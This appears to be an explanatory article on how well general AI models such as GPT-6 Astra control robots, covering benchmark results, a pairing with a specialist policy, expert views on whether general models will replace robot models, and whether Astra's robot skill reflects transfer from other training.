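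The models usually identified the right next step but ran out of actions before finishing, or made a mistake they couldn't undo, such as flicking a pen lid out of reach. Weaker models wasted many actions on failed grasps. The best score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026, while the lowest cost per completed step fell to about a sixth. Four months is a short time for estimating a trend, especially since the result depends on a few record-setting models.

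A general model can also supervise a faster specialist. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Physical Intelligence's pi-0.5 controlled the robot for 85.6% of the steps, and Astra generated or corrected the rest. On 50 attempts at RoboDojo tasks, the two models together scored 62.60 out of 100, while Astra alone scored 37.81. Together they were much better than Astra alone at folding clothes and building towers, but worse at sorting objects according to spoken-style instructions.

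### Will general models replace robot models?

Some researchers expect one large model to take over both reasoning and movement. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that this was "totally possible". Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, predicted that GPT-7 might solve robot intelligence, according to 徐. In November 2026, OpenAI dissolved its robotics team and moved the researchers into groups that work on general models and products. It said the change would speed up robot development.

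Others think robots will still need their own models. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, pointed out to Williams that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on a robot. He said a robot would need a small local model in case its internet connection failed. Chen Boyuan, who founded a robotics company, found that GPT-6 could take 40 minutes to an hour to pick up a cup. In an informal survey of over 100 researchers at a robotics conference, about a third thought robot research was finished, while the largest group saw general models as tools.

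Newer general models have strengthened the first view. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time on 16 real-world tasks from the company XDOF, and that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. The newer model tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done in those tests. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that general models rank first and second in an index that combines several robot benchmarks. But the best one fully completes only about a tenth of the hardest real-robot tasks in one of those benchmarks, and each success takes around 30 minutes and costs around $115. Speed and cost are still good reasons to use a specialist, at least for tasks it can already do.

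### Is Astra's skill transfer?

If Astra trained only on text, images, code and computer use, its robot control would be a striking case of transfer, since it would have learned to move an arm without any recordings of one. If it trained on many robot recordings, it would be closer to RT-2, which learned from both web data and robots, and its lead over the specialists would be weaker evidence of how far general training transfers to robots.

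Too little is publicly known about GPT-6 Astra's training data to tell whether it included robot recordings. In the release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which could have been made with or without such recordings. The company had a robotics team from 2024, so it could have had suitable recordings. Zhang and colleagues did no robot training of their own for their test, but this doesn't rule out earlier training by OpenAI.

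Training on the web is clearly not enough by itself. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, completed less than 1% of the RoboDojo tasks with the same controls, so something in Astra's size or training made a large difference. People in the industry whose views 徐 collected disagree about what it was. Some suspect that OpenAI paid people to build and label many 3D scenes. Others think the skill came from reinforcement learning on programming tasks, including work in virtual environments.

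Playground compared 21 language models and found a rank correlation of 0.81 between their coding scores and their robot ratings, which gives the second theory some support. The correlation doesn't show that learning to code improves robot control, because larger and better-trained models would tend to do well at both.

GPT-6.2 Astra is much better at controlling robots than its coding scores predict. Its rating is 382 points above the trend for models released before October, so its odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark are about nine times what the trend predicts. Adjusting for general intelligence scores barely reduces the gap. Playground believes AI companies have begun to fine-tune their models for robots, though it can't confirm this from public results. If so, the newest scores are weaker evidence of transfer than those from September.
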